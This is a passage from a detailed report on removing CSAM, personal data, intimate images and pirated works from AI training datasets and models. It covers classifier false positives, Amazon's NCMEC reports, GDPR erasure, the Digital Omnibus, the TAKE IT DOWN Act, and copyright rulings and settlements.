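The classifier finds 2,700 illegal images but also wrongly flags about 5.85 million lawful ones, so only about one flag in 2,170 is correct. At ten seconds per picture, one person working full time would need eight years to review the flags, and that person would have to work for a body with permission to view the material. For at least half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than one in every 2.2 million lawful images.

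The problem arises because abuse images are rare in the dataset, which statisticians call a low base rate. The same classifier would do well if half the images were illegal. It would also do better on a small pool of likely candidates, which is how Thiel used one.

Exact hash matching has almost no false alarms, so it can search billions of files and return a list short enough for analysts to check. If the hash lists cover 2,000 of the 3,000 illegal images in the example, the developer can remove and report those first. The classifier catches 900 of the remaining 1,000 but still flags the same 5.85 million lawful pictures, so only about one flag in 6,500 is correct.

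A developer can still use such a poor list by deleting everything on it without review. This removes only 0.1% of the dataset, a loss few developers would notice. Reporting everything on the list would be a mistake, because almost every report would be false. A flag that is right once in thousands of times also probably falls short of the "actual knowledge" that triggers the US reporting duty. It therefore makes sense to set a loose threshold for removal and a strict one for reporting.

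### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before training its models. It used one loose threshold for both removal and reporting, removing 1,098,047 possible matches and reporting all of them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). In 2024 it had reported 30,744 items from its AI datasets.

*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star in January 2026, traced the reports to Amazon's checks of its AI training data. An Amazon spokesperson said that a tool had compared the data with hashes of known abuse images, and that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. The reports gave almost no information about where the pictures had come from. "There's nothing then that can be done with those reports," said Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's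 tipline. Without a web address, NCMEC could not ask a website to take a picture down or help the police find whoever had posted it.

Amazon replied that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack usable detail because the data came from third parties, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. It said it had also set up a separate channel to keep these reports apart from its others, and that it over-reported on purpose by using "an over-inclusive threshold for scanning". Exact matching has no threshold, so Amazon was probably using perceptual hashes.

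A few months later, Amazon (2026) wrote in a letter to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that people had reviewed the reports produced by the over-inclusive threshold and found 99.60% of them to be false positives. The reviewers confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671.

These figures show the base-rate problem in practice. Amazon does not give the exact number of items scanned, but even if it was only two billion, the tool wrongly flagged about one lawful item in 1,800. That error rate is lower than the classifier's in the example, yet more than 99% of the reports were still false.

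The loose threshold was a defensible way to protect the model, since Amazon kept at least 4,376 illegal items out of training and lost about a million items out of billions. But it was close to useless for reporting crimes, and it left a charity to do the checking. The missing addresses are harder to excuse. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, NCMEC told the committee that an Amazon representative had described systems "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user. Yet Amazon later found addresses for at least some of the confirmed items and sent them to NCMEC. Developers can avoid this problem by storing the source address and crawl date with every file.

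According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon had changed its process by August 2026 so that people confirm detections from the public web before the company reports them, and the reports include source addresses, file names and the files themselves.

Other developers' numbers are hard to compare with Amazon's. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan their training data and have reported possible CSAM from it. Meta said it scans but did not say whether it had found anything, and Anthropic said it scans but has made no such reports. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company with few reports has cleaner data, a stricter threshold or a shorter hash list.

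### How the reports became a "flood" of AI images

For about six months, much of the public mistook Amazon's reports for reports of AI-generated abuse images. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that such images were flooding the internet, citing 485,000 AI-related reports to NCMEC in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000.

*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn, traces the confusion to the reporting form, which has a single checkbox for "Generative AI". Companies tick it when a model has produced an abuse image, when a user has typed a request for one, or when a scan has found an old photograph in training data. At least 78% of the reports behind the headline involved no AI-generated images. A press release for a Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models had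 repeated the mistaken reading.

Pfefferkorn blames both organisations. NCMEC had known since at least February 2025 that companies used the checkbox in different ways, and Amazon could have cleared up the matter with a short note. NCMEC replied that it was modernising the form, but that a better form would not help if companies left out the details. Amazon's reports had not even included the file or its hash. NCMEC also said it had only just learned about the false positives.

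Pfefferkorn's letter first described all 380,000 reports as known CSAM, which was the natural reading of Amazon's statement at the time. If the full-year error rate applied to those months, only about 1,500 of the reports were known CSAM. The public had mistaken mostly harmless pictures for hundreds of thousands of newly generated abuse images.

The correction can also go too far. Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that reports of AI-generated CSAM were very low in volume. Two months later, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) broke down the 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025. Of the reports that did not come from Amazon, more than 7,000 were about users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM, more than 30,000 were about attempts to generate it from uploaded images and text prompts, and more than 145,000 were about users altering abuse files with AI tools. Another 133,000 were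 too vague to classify. These numbers are not small, though they are far below 485,000 generated images in six months.

The same breakdown lists more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data from companies other than Amazon. In January, NCMEC had said that other companies together made only "a handful" of such reports. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and NCMEC's published figures do not show how many of the 12,000 reports have been confirmed.

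### Material missed and lawful material removed

After a careful search using several lists of known CSAM, a dataset may still contain abuse images that no analyst has reviewed, altered copies of listed images, and pictures in which the person's age is unclear. The lists also do not cover intimate images of adults published without their consent, and Thiel told Hendrix that LAION-5B contained many of these. A nudity detector such as NudeNet can flag such images, but it cannot determine whether the person consented.

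A developer who downloaded a picture before the website deleted it still has the file. Checking the links again would miss these pictures, so the developer has to scan the stored files.

Filtering can also remove lawful material. Exact matching against a well-reviewed list rarely does this. Classifiers and keyword filters do it much more often, because medical photographs can resemble illegal ones, and sexual health lessons and survivors' accounts of abuse share many words with abusive text.

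Most of the evidence on lawful material comes from text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested two word lists and two classifiers that developers use to filter pretraining data. These filters target slurs, toxicity and sexual vocabulary, not CSAM specifically. Two student annotators judged 500 sentences from the web and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. This figure exaggerates the filters' overall error, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other.

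Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that the list of sexual words caught 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. They also cite earlier research in which such lists removed non-pornographic writing by sex educators. Because a word list ignores context, it removes warnings about abuse as well as advertisements for it.

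A developer can measure this error in text by having people read a sample of what the filter removed, if the text is legal to hold. Nobody can safely do the same with flagged images, because some may be illegal to open. LAION's staff did not look at individual images among the 65 million they removed, so nobody knows how many were medical or family photographs.

This difference supports separate rules for images and text. A developer can err towards deleting images, because a wrongly deleted picture is usually one of many similar ones and keeping an abuse image may be a crime. With text, a broad filter can remove most of what a model would have learned about a subject, including how survivors describe abuse and how doctors and teachers discuss it. Leaving out all photographs of children, as Thiel suggests, would exclude unlisted abuse images more reliably than any classifier, but it has the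 same drawback as a broad text filter, because it would remove an entire lawful subject from the data.

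## Deleting personal data on request or by order

Removal under privacy law usually starts with a request from the person concerned, although a regulator can also order it. Developers cannot use a hash list to identify which personal data to remove, because whether the data is lawful can depend on where it is used and whether the person objects. A CV, for example, is lawful on its owner's website and may be lawful in a training dataset until the owner objects.

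The main rule is the right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It binds "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. A developer, a dataset's curators and a company that runs someone else's model can all be controllers. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and Hong and colleagues point out that the definition does not exempt information that is already public.

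### When a person can demand erasure

A person can demand erasure on any of six grounds:

- The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
- The person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue.
- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- The controller collected the data from a child for an online service.

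Developers who scrape the web rarely have consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people in the data. Objection is then the most useful ground for deletion. The person gives reasons specific to their situation, and the developer must stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

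The exceptions to erasure cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, legal claims, and research or archiving that erasure would seriously impair. A university that curates a dataset could invoke the research exception, but it would struggle to show that deleting one CV from billions of rows would impair its research.

The controller normally has one month to respond to an erasure request. A controller that has published the data, such as the host of an open dataset, must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request. A host that doesn't know who downloaded the dataset can do little more than post a notice. Regulators can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in March 2024.

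### What the CommonPool audit found

Few people whose personal data is in a training dataset know it is there. Hong and colleagues used a random 0.1% sample of DataComp CommonPool to estimate how much personal data remained after the dataset's makers had tried to protect privacy.

The sample included credit card numbers, passport numbers and résumés. Hong and colleagues estimate that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 images of résumés, or about one in every 94,000 pictures.

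CommonPool's makers ran a face detector on the images so that the download script could blur the detected faces. The audit estimates that the detector missed at least 100 million real faces. In the makers' own tests, it found 90.5% of faces, against 93.8% for a commercial alternative, so on those figures the commercial tool would have cut missed faces by only about a third. Users can also switch the blurring off. The dataset includes the position of each detected face, which makes it easier to extract the faces that the makers wanted to hide.

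These estimates scale up from a sample, so they are rougher for rare documents than for faces.

### Whether a trained model holds personal data

A training record with someone's name and phone number is clearly personal data. The right to erasure also applies to a model trained on that record if the model's weights contain personal data, but European regulators have given different answers on whether they do.

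The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, answered that it depends on the model. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though the model contains no readable records. The GDPR stops applying to the model only if it is anonymous, which requires two things to be true of every person in the training data:

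- The likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that queries would produce the person's data, intentionally or not, is insignificant.

Both parts of the test take account of all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the technology available. Access also matters, so a model might pass while only a company's employees can use it but fail once the company publishes its weights. Some models fail by design, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

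The developer has to supply the evidence. The test is demanding because it applies to each person separately, so a single phone number that users can readily obtain would be enough to fail it.

The EDPB says that if a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. If the model still holds personal data, a company that deploys it has to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. When a developer keeps using an unlawfully trained model that still holds personal data, regulators decide case by case what to do, and their powers can include ordering the model's deletion.

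Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, had reached the opposite conclusion five months earlier. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. A model receives the name "Mia Müller" only as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights represent only how such fragments relate to one another. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property. In the HmbBfDI's view, neither the fragments nor the weights do this.

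The HmbBfDI also doubts that extraction attacks change its conclusion. A model can produce a true statement by chance, and outsiders rarely have the training data needed to check whether it memorised the statement. An attack may also take disproportionate effort or break German law, and EU case law counts only lawful and proportionate means of identification. In its view, a person can therefore demand erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not of anything in the model.

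The argument about fragments would also exempt text files, which store a name as small units that mean nothing separately. Those files are still personal data because software can put the units back together. The HmbBfDI argues more convincingly that a model, unlike an encrypted file, has no key that restores all the original data. But a person who wants their phone number erased is harmed if the model returns that number, even if the rest of the training data can't be recovered. Researchers have also extracted a near-complete copy of a Harry Potter book from Llama, which shows that a model can sometimes return long passages.

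The argument about effort is stronger for some models than for others. The HmbBfDI acknowledges a study in which the queries cost only $200, but replies that this figure excludes the expertise needed and the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text. That reply is fair for an outsider, but the developer already has the training data, and users sometimes obtain personal data without attacking the model.

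*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position between the two. It argues that a model contains only the few pieces of personal data it has memorised, usually because they appeared often in training, and that these count as personal data only where someone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that retrieves them.

| View | What the model holds | What a person can have erased |
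|---|---|---|
| EDPB | Possibly personal data; the developer must show otherwise | Data in the model, unless it is anonymous |
| HmbBfDI | No personal data | Inputs and outputs only |
| VISCHER | The few data it memorised | Memorised data that a likely prompt would reveal |

The EDPB's test is the safest guide for a developer because national regulators adopted it together and it is more recent. But it is not binding law, and later decisions have been inconsistent.

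In an urgent proceeding in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training. It also held that the ban on processing sensitive data about third parties mentioned in those posts applied only after they asked for removal. That holding makes individual requests more important, but the ruling addressed training, not what the finished model contained.

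In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name, may be personal data for an organisation that can identify the person but not for one that cannot. This reasoning is consistent with VISCHER's view. The Munich ruling of November 2025 applied copyright law, but its finding that ChatGPT contained song lyrics is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view.

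Under 2025 guidance from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, a developer may have to retrain a model to satisfy a request, but can filter the model's output instead if retraining would be disproportionate.

### California

Since January 2025, the California Consumer Privacy Act has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill that added this language, as finding it "fascinating" that anyone would deny that models store private data.

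California's right to delete is narrower than Europe's, though. It covers information that a business collected from the consumer, so it applies much more clearly to a user's conversations with a chatbot than to a CV scraped from another website. The Act also excludes much publicly available information. Hong and colleagues add that the Act applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of $25 million, and so might not bind an academic group that compiles a dataset. So although California rejects Hamburg's view of models, most people whose data was scraped cannot benefit from that.

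### Following one request

Suppose Ana, who lives in Spain, finds her old CV in a dataset that a company used to train its chatbot. The CV shows her name, email address, phone number and photograph. She objects to the processing and asks the company to erase her data.

When a woman asks a company to delete her CV from its training data, the company first has to find it. Searching for her name would also return other people's records, so she sends the CV's web address and the email address printed on it. If the company has reasonable doubts about her identity, it can ask for more proof, but it shouldn't demand a passport scan when an email from the printed address would do.

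Finding pictures is harder. The makers of LAION-5B offered a tool that let people search the dataset for pictures of themselves, but Hong and colleagues note that strangers could also use it to gather information about them. The public version is no longer available. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool, offers a different search and opt-out tool. Both tools rely on people suspecting that they are in the dataset.

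The company then deletes the CV image, its caption and any copies, including those in derived datasets. It tells the organisations it gave the data to about the deletion, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. These steps do not change the chatbot's weights.

The third task is to keep Ana out of the next collection, which requires the company to keep some record of her. If it deletes everything about her, it can't recognise her CV when its crawler finds another copy.

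A hashed suppression list makes that record much less revealing. The company converts Ana's email address to a standard form, computes its hash and stores only the hash, so the list no longer shows her address to anyone who opens it. When the company processes new data, it hashes every email address it finds and drops any record whose hash is on the list.

Plain hashes protect phone numbers and other guessable identifiers poorly, because a computer can quickly hash all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into the hashes, and storing the key elsewhere, prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The list normally remains personal data for the company, which can still use it to single Ana out. But it holds far less about her than the CV did, and the company should use it only to honour her request.

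The list works best for unique identifiers. A hashed email address rarely matches the wrong records, while a hashed name could remove pages about thousands of people and still miss pages that shorten the name to "A. García". Photographs are the hardest case because, to recognise Ana in new pictures, the company would need a numerical template of her face, which is itself sensitive biometric data, and would have to scan everyone else's face to find hers. Storing a hash of the known photograph is less intrusive, but it catches only copies of that photograph.

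Since August 2026, California has required data brokers to fetch deletion requests from a state platform at least every 45 days and compare the hashed identifiers in them with their own records. The rule covers companies that sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship, so it doesn't normally apply to a developer that only trains on such data.

The website hosting the CV can also use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl follows these instructions, but a new instruction doesn't change old snapshots. Hong and colleagues found that CommonPool uses snapshots from 2014 to 2022, before many websites began to block AI crawlers, and that its download script doesn't check for current site-wide blocks.

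### The names ChatGPT would not print

The last task is to stop the existing chatbot from stating Ana's data. Retraining it without one CV would cost far more than most companies would accept, so they usually filter its output instead.

Such a filter can be crude. In late 2024 ChatGPT users found that the chat stopped with an error message whenever a reply reached the name "David Mayer". The same happened with several other names, including the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the Australian mayor Brian Hood. Hood had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said that he had gone to prison for bribery he had helped to expose. OpenAI restored "David Mayer" and said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, so a block did not necessarily mean that someone had made a privacy request.

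Developers who used the same models through OpenAI's API could still get the names, because the filter was part of the chat product and did not change the models' weights.

The name filter also affected people who had not requested it. The block on "David Mayer" applied to everyone with that name, so a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. A blocked name on a web page could interrupt a summary of the whole page, so a site's owner could include one to keep ChatGPT from reading it. The blocks also drew worldwide attention to the people named, who may have wanted less attention. A filter that matches only a name also can't stop a false story that instead identifies its subject as the mayor of a particular town.

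A better filter would block only the data in the request. For Ana, the company could block her phone number wherever it appears, but not her name. This is harder when the complaint is about false information. After a public figure complained in 2024 that ChatGPT kept getting his date of birth wrong, OpenAI replied that it could not block the date without blocking everything else about him.

### The Digital Omnibus and sensitive data

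The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, but they are not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027 and that the two will then negotiate.

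The most important change for removal concerns sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. The GDPR bans processing such data except under narrow conditions, and a web-scale dataset almost certainly contains some. The Commission proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI, which comes with a duty to remove sensitive data. Under the text quoted by the Council of European Dentists, CED (2026), developers must take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If they still identify some in a dataset "or in the AI system or AI model", they must remove it.

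That wording assumes that a model can contain personal data, so it would be hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view if adopted. But every version has included an exception.

| Version | When the developer need not remove the data |
|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Removal would take disproportionate effort |
| Council draft, first half of 2026 | Removal is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model |
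| Council position, October 2026 | Removal is technically impossible |

The middle row is based on Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), under the October position, if removing the data is technically impossible, a developer would have to keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties.

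A developer can nearly always retrain a model without certain records, so removal is rarely "impossible", but it is often disproportionately expensive. If developers were excused whenever removal is "disproportionate", the duty would in practice apply to datasets and seldom to weights. Either condition would be weaker than the position an EDPB task force on ChatGPT took in May 2024. Bloomberg Tax quotes the task force as saying that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance".

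The duty also starts only when a developer identifies sensitive data, which gives developers a reason not to look for it. The requirement to avoid collecting such data limits this incentive. In April 2026, the Council presidency proposed a restriction that also limits it, by confining the exception to "incidental and residual" data (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). Cornelißen reports that the October position keeps this restriction. Under this restriction, a company could not use the exception to collect medical records on purpose.

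Under the Council's position, developers may rely on legitimate interests to process ordinary personal data. The April note recommended dropping this provision, partly because regulators already accept that basis and partly because the Commission had paired it with an unconditional right to object, which could be technically difficult to honour. The October text restored the provision but refers to the existing right to object, under which a developer can refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons. This would protect someone like Ana less than the Commission's proposal would.

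Critics' concerns go beyond the right to object. *AI* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, argues that AI companies' interests would automatically override people's rights, and that the safeguards the Council added would apply anyway. The claim about safeguards is correct, because they refer to existing articles of the GDPR. The claim about automatic override is less certain, because Cornelißen reads the text as keeping the balancing test that is already part of the legitimate-interests basis.

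White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. Cornelißen explains that part of the idea returned in a new article, under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in them. A developer that buys such data might then have no duty to erase them, although the seller still would.

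### Keeping sensitive data to detect bias

EU law also lets developers keep some sensitive data to make AI safer. Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For example, a company can't check whether its hiring system rejects more applicants from an ethnic minority unless it knows which applicants belong to that minority.

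The provider must show that it could not correct the bias using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access to the personal data, limit their reuse, record why it needed them and not pass them to anyone else. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or when their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act has been in force since July 2026. The Commission had proposed moving this permission to a new article and extending it to other AI systems and models. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* reports that the Council's negotiating position allowed "limited processing" for this purpose. A developer whose system is not high-risk should check the amended Act before relying on the permission.

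The duty to delete can conflict with repeated testing for bias. Bias may return when a developer updates a model, and by then the developer may have deleted the data needed to detect it. Keeping the data indefinitely in case of a future update would defeat the deletion rule, so the developer needs to set a retention period that covers planned tests and collect new data for later ones.

The permission covers only bias. A developer that wanted to keep leaked medical records so that it could train a model to recognise them and refuse to repeat them would need another legal basis, even though the aim was to protect the people in the records.

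## Takedown notices and court-ordered destruction of copies

A takedown notice or destruction order concerns copies of one picture or one work, so it covers less than a privacy request, which covers whatever an organisation holds about a person. Lawmakers wrote the rules for these notices and orders with websites and physical copies in mind, so the rules fit training data poorly.

### Intimate images and the 48-hour limit

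The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lets people demand that a platform remove an intimate image of them that someone published without their consent. It applies to real photographs and videos and to "digital forgeries", fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing.

The Act binds websites, online services and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' own content, such as social networks. It also binds sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It exempts email, broadband providers and most sites whose operators choose the content themselves. A valid notice is in writing and contains:

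- the signature of the person shown, or of someone authorised to act for them
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual
- contact details.

The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, says in its guidance for businesses that victims do not have to report each duplicate. Read literally, though, "identical" excludes cropped or recompressed versions, which the victim may have to report separately.

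A platform that removes an image in good faith is protected from liability even if the image turns out to be lawful, and the Act gives the uploader no procedure for objecting. Platforms therefore have a strong incentive to remove images whose legality is unclear.

Enforcement began on 19 May 2026, when the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make them. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, and non-profits are not exempt. Early on, the agency sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The FTC wrote that these companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. Victims can report a platform that misses the deadline, but the Act does not give them a right to sue it.

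A separate part of the Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars for 15* (Cole, 2026) reports the first sentence in a case under the Act, 15 years in prison for crimes that involved both real and AI-generated images. This offence requires publication, so a developer does not commit it merely by holding a training copy.

### Whether the Act reaches a training set

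If a man posts an intimate photograph of his former partner on an image-sharing site, a crawler may copy it before she finds out. Even if she sends a valid notice and the site deletes the picture the next day, other copies may remain.

| Where the copy is | Must anyone remove it under the Act? |
|---|---|
| The site where he posted it | Yes, within 48 hours |
| A row with the link and caption in a public dataset | Probably not, because the row contains no image |
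| An image file in a dataset on a public hosting platform | Perhaps, if the platform is mainly a forum for users' content |
| A developer's private training files | Almost certainly not |
| The weights of a trained model | Almost certainly not |

A takedown notice must concern an image "published on the covered platform", which is the main obstacle to using one to remove training data. Images in a private training set are not published, and a company that only develops models does not run a forum for users' content.

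The hardest case is a social network that trains models on its users' posts. It is a covered platform, and the clause on identical copies does not expressly limit the duty to copies that users can see. The woman could argue that the company must also delete the copy in its training files if it knows the copy is there. The company would reply that the procedure applies only to published images. The company's reading fits the rest of the Act better, but the FTC's guidance does not address this.

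Her notice still has some effect on training data, because deleting the picture breaks the dataset's link to it. For copies that developers already have, she needs other law:

- If she was under 18 in the picture, it may be CSAM. A developer that learns it has the file then risks prosecution for keeping it.
- If EU privacy law applies, she can send the developer an erasure request.
- If she took the photograph herself, she normally owns the copyright and can use the remedies described below. If her former partner took it, he normally owns the copyright.
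- A US law from 2022 lets her sue anyone who discloses the image knowing that she did not consent, or recklessly ignoring whether she did. This could help against someone who keeps distributing a dataset containing the image after she has complained.

An adult in the United States whose former partner took an intimate picture of her can also use StopNCII.org, which creates a hash of the picture on her own device and shares only the hash with participating companies. NCMEC runs a similar service for images of minors. Developers outside these schemes have no duty to check the hashes, so she has no dependable way to get the picture out of a private training set.

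### Copyright notices

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created a takedown procedure for copyright owners in the United States. A host avoids liability for infringing files its users upload if it meets certain conditions, including removing a file promptly after a valid notice. The notice must identify the work and the file's location, and the sender must declare under penalty of perjury that they act for the owner. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, this law lets the uploader object. The host then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

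An author who finds a pirated copy of their novel in a dataset on a hosting platform can send the platform a takedown notice. A platform that ignores the notice can lose its protection from liability for what its users store. A developer that scraped the novel for itself has no such protection to lose, so the author has to sue.

### A court's power to order destruction

When a copyright owner wins a lawsuit, the court can award money and, under section 503 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, order the destruction, or "other reasonable disposition", of all copies that the defendant made or used in violation of the owner's rights. It can also impound copies while the case continues.

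A court's power to order the destruction of infringing copies extends to plates, moulds, film negatives and "other articles by means of which such copies may be reproduced". A copyright owner could therefore argue that a court can have a model destroyed either because its weights are themselves an infringing copy or because they are an article that produces infringing copies, as a printing plate does.

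Both arguments have limits. Copyright law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. A model that can recite a whole novel plausibly fits that definition, but one that learned only the main character's name does not. The comparison with a printing plate is also imperfect, because a plate prints one work and a model has many lawful uses. Under Section 503, a court "may" order destruction, so a judge could find infringement and still require only an output filter.

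Fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, can protect a model from court-ordered destruction without protecting the copied files. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirate sites was not.

### What Anthropic has to destroy

Anthropic settled that case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires the company to destroy every file it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies that originate from those files. Anthropic must do this within 30 days of final judgment and certify the deletion in writing to the authors' lawyers. It may keep the copies it scanned and anything derived from them.

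The court gave final approval and entered judgment on 20 July 2026, so the deadline for destruction was 19 August. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists several appeals, including two by law firms over fees and one by an author with broader complaints. The authors' payments depend on when the appeals end, but the destruction deadline runs from the judgment.

The agreement exempts files that Anthropic has a legal duty to preserve. Writer Beware reports lawsuits by 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement. If those lawsuits concern the same files, Anthropic probably has to keep some as evidence.

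The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete any model. When one author objected to this, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that such requests "go beyond the scope of this Settlement". The court also cited Anthropic's statement that no part of the two pirate datasets was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially.

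That statement does not cover research models or others that Anthropic never released. If such a model's weights contained a pirated book, an author could argue that the weights are a copy originating from the pirated file. This argument is weak under the settlement because the court refused to order model deletion. That refusal would not necessarily decide a future lawsuit, because the authors gave up only claims about past copying. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) stresses that they kept their claims over what the models produce.

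### Munich and London on what weights contain

Two European courts ruled within a week of each other on whether a model's weights contain a copy.

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Munich Regional Court I, 11 November 2025 | High Court in London, 4 November 2025 |
| Models | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Stable Diffusion |
| Works | Lyrics of nine German songs | Photographs |
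| Evidence on memorisation | Simple prompts returned the lyrics | Getty did not claim that the weights stored its photographs |
| Are the weights a copy? | Yes, of these lyrics | No |
| Appeal | Pending in July 2026 | Permission granted in December 2025 |

GEMA collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers. The Munich court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). The court did not think it mattered how memorisation works in detail or that the model stores probabilities rather than text. It held OpenAI, not the users who wrote the prompts, responsible for the output.

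OpenAI relied on the copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court accepted this exception for the copies developers make when they assemble training data, but not for memorisation in the model. On this reasoning, a developer might lawfully hold the training files and still infringe copyright through the model. The Anthropic settlement is almost the reverse, since the company destroys files but keeps its models.

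In London, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself, which took place outside the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but only if it had at some point contained a copy of the work. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained one.

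The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright with its latest* describes the two rulings as directly contradictory. They differ on how to describe weights, but the evidence also differed. The Munich court had seen the model reproduce the lyrics, whereas Getty's argument did not depend on memorisation. An English court might decide differently about a model that returned a photograph almost unchanged.

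Both rulings could change on appeal. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an online case summary, lists the German appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, which could refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Getty has permission to appeal to the English Court of Appeal on the point about infringing copies.

### How far a destruction order would reach

If model weights are not copies, an order to destroy infringing copies normally covers only the dataset and its backups. To have the model destroyed too, the copyright owner would have to argue that it is comparable to a printing plate.

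If a model's weights can count as copies of the works it memorised, a destruction order could cover every server that stores the model. Everyone who downloaded an open-weight model might also hold an infringing copy. The copyright owner would have to prove memorisation separately for each work.

Even the Munich court did not order OpenAI to destroy a model. It prohibited the company from reproducing the lyrics or storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and left the amount of damages to be decided later. The court acknowledged that developers cannot easily remove training data from a finished model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that compliance may require output filters, licences or retraining of future versions. A filter would stop the model from printing the lyrics, but if the weights are a copy, that copy would remain. To comply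 with the ban on storage, OpenAI would have to get a licence, change the model or move it out of Germany.

### When a court forbids deletion

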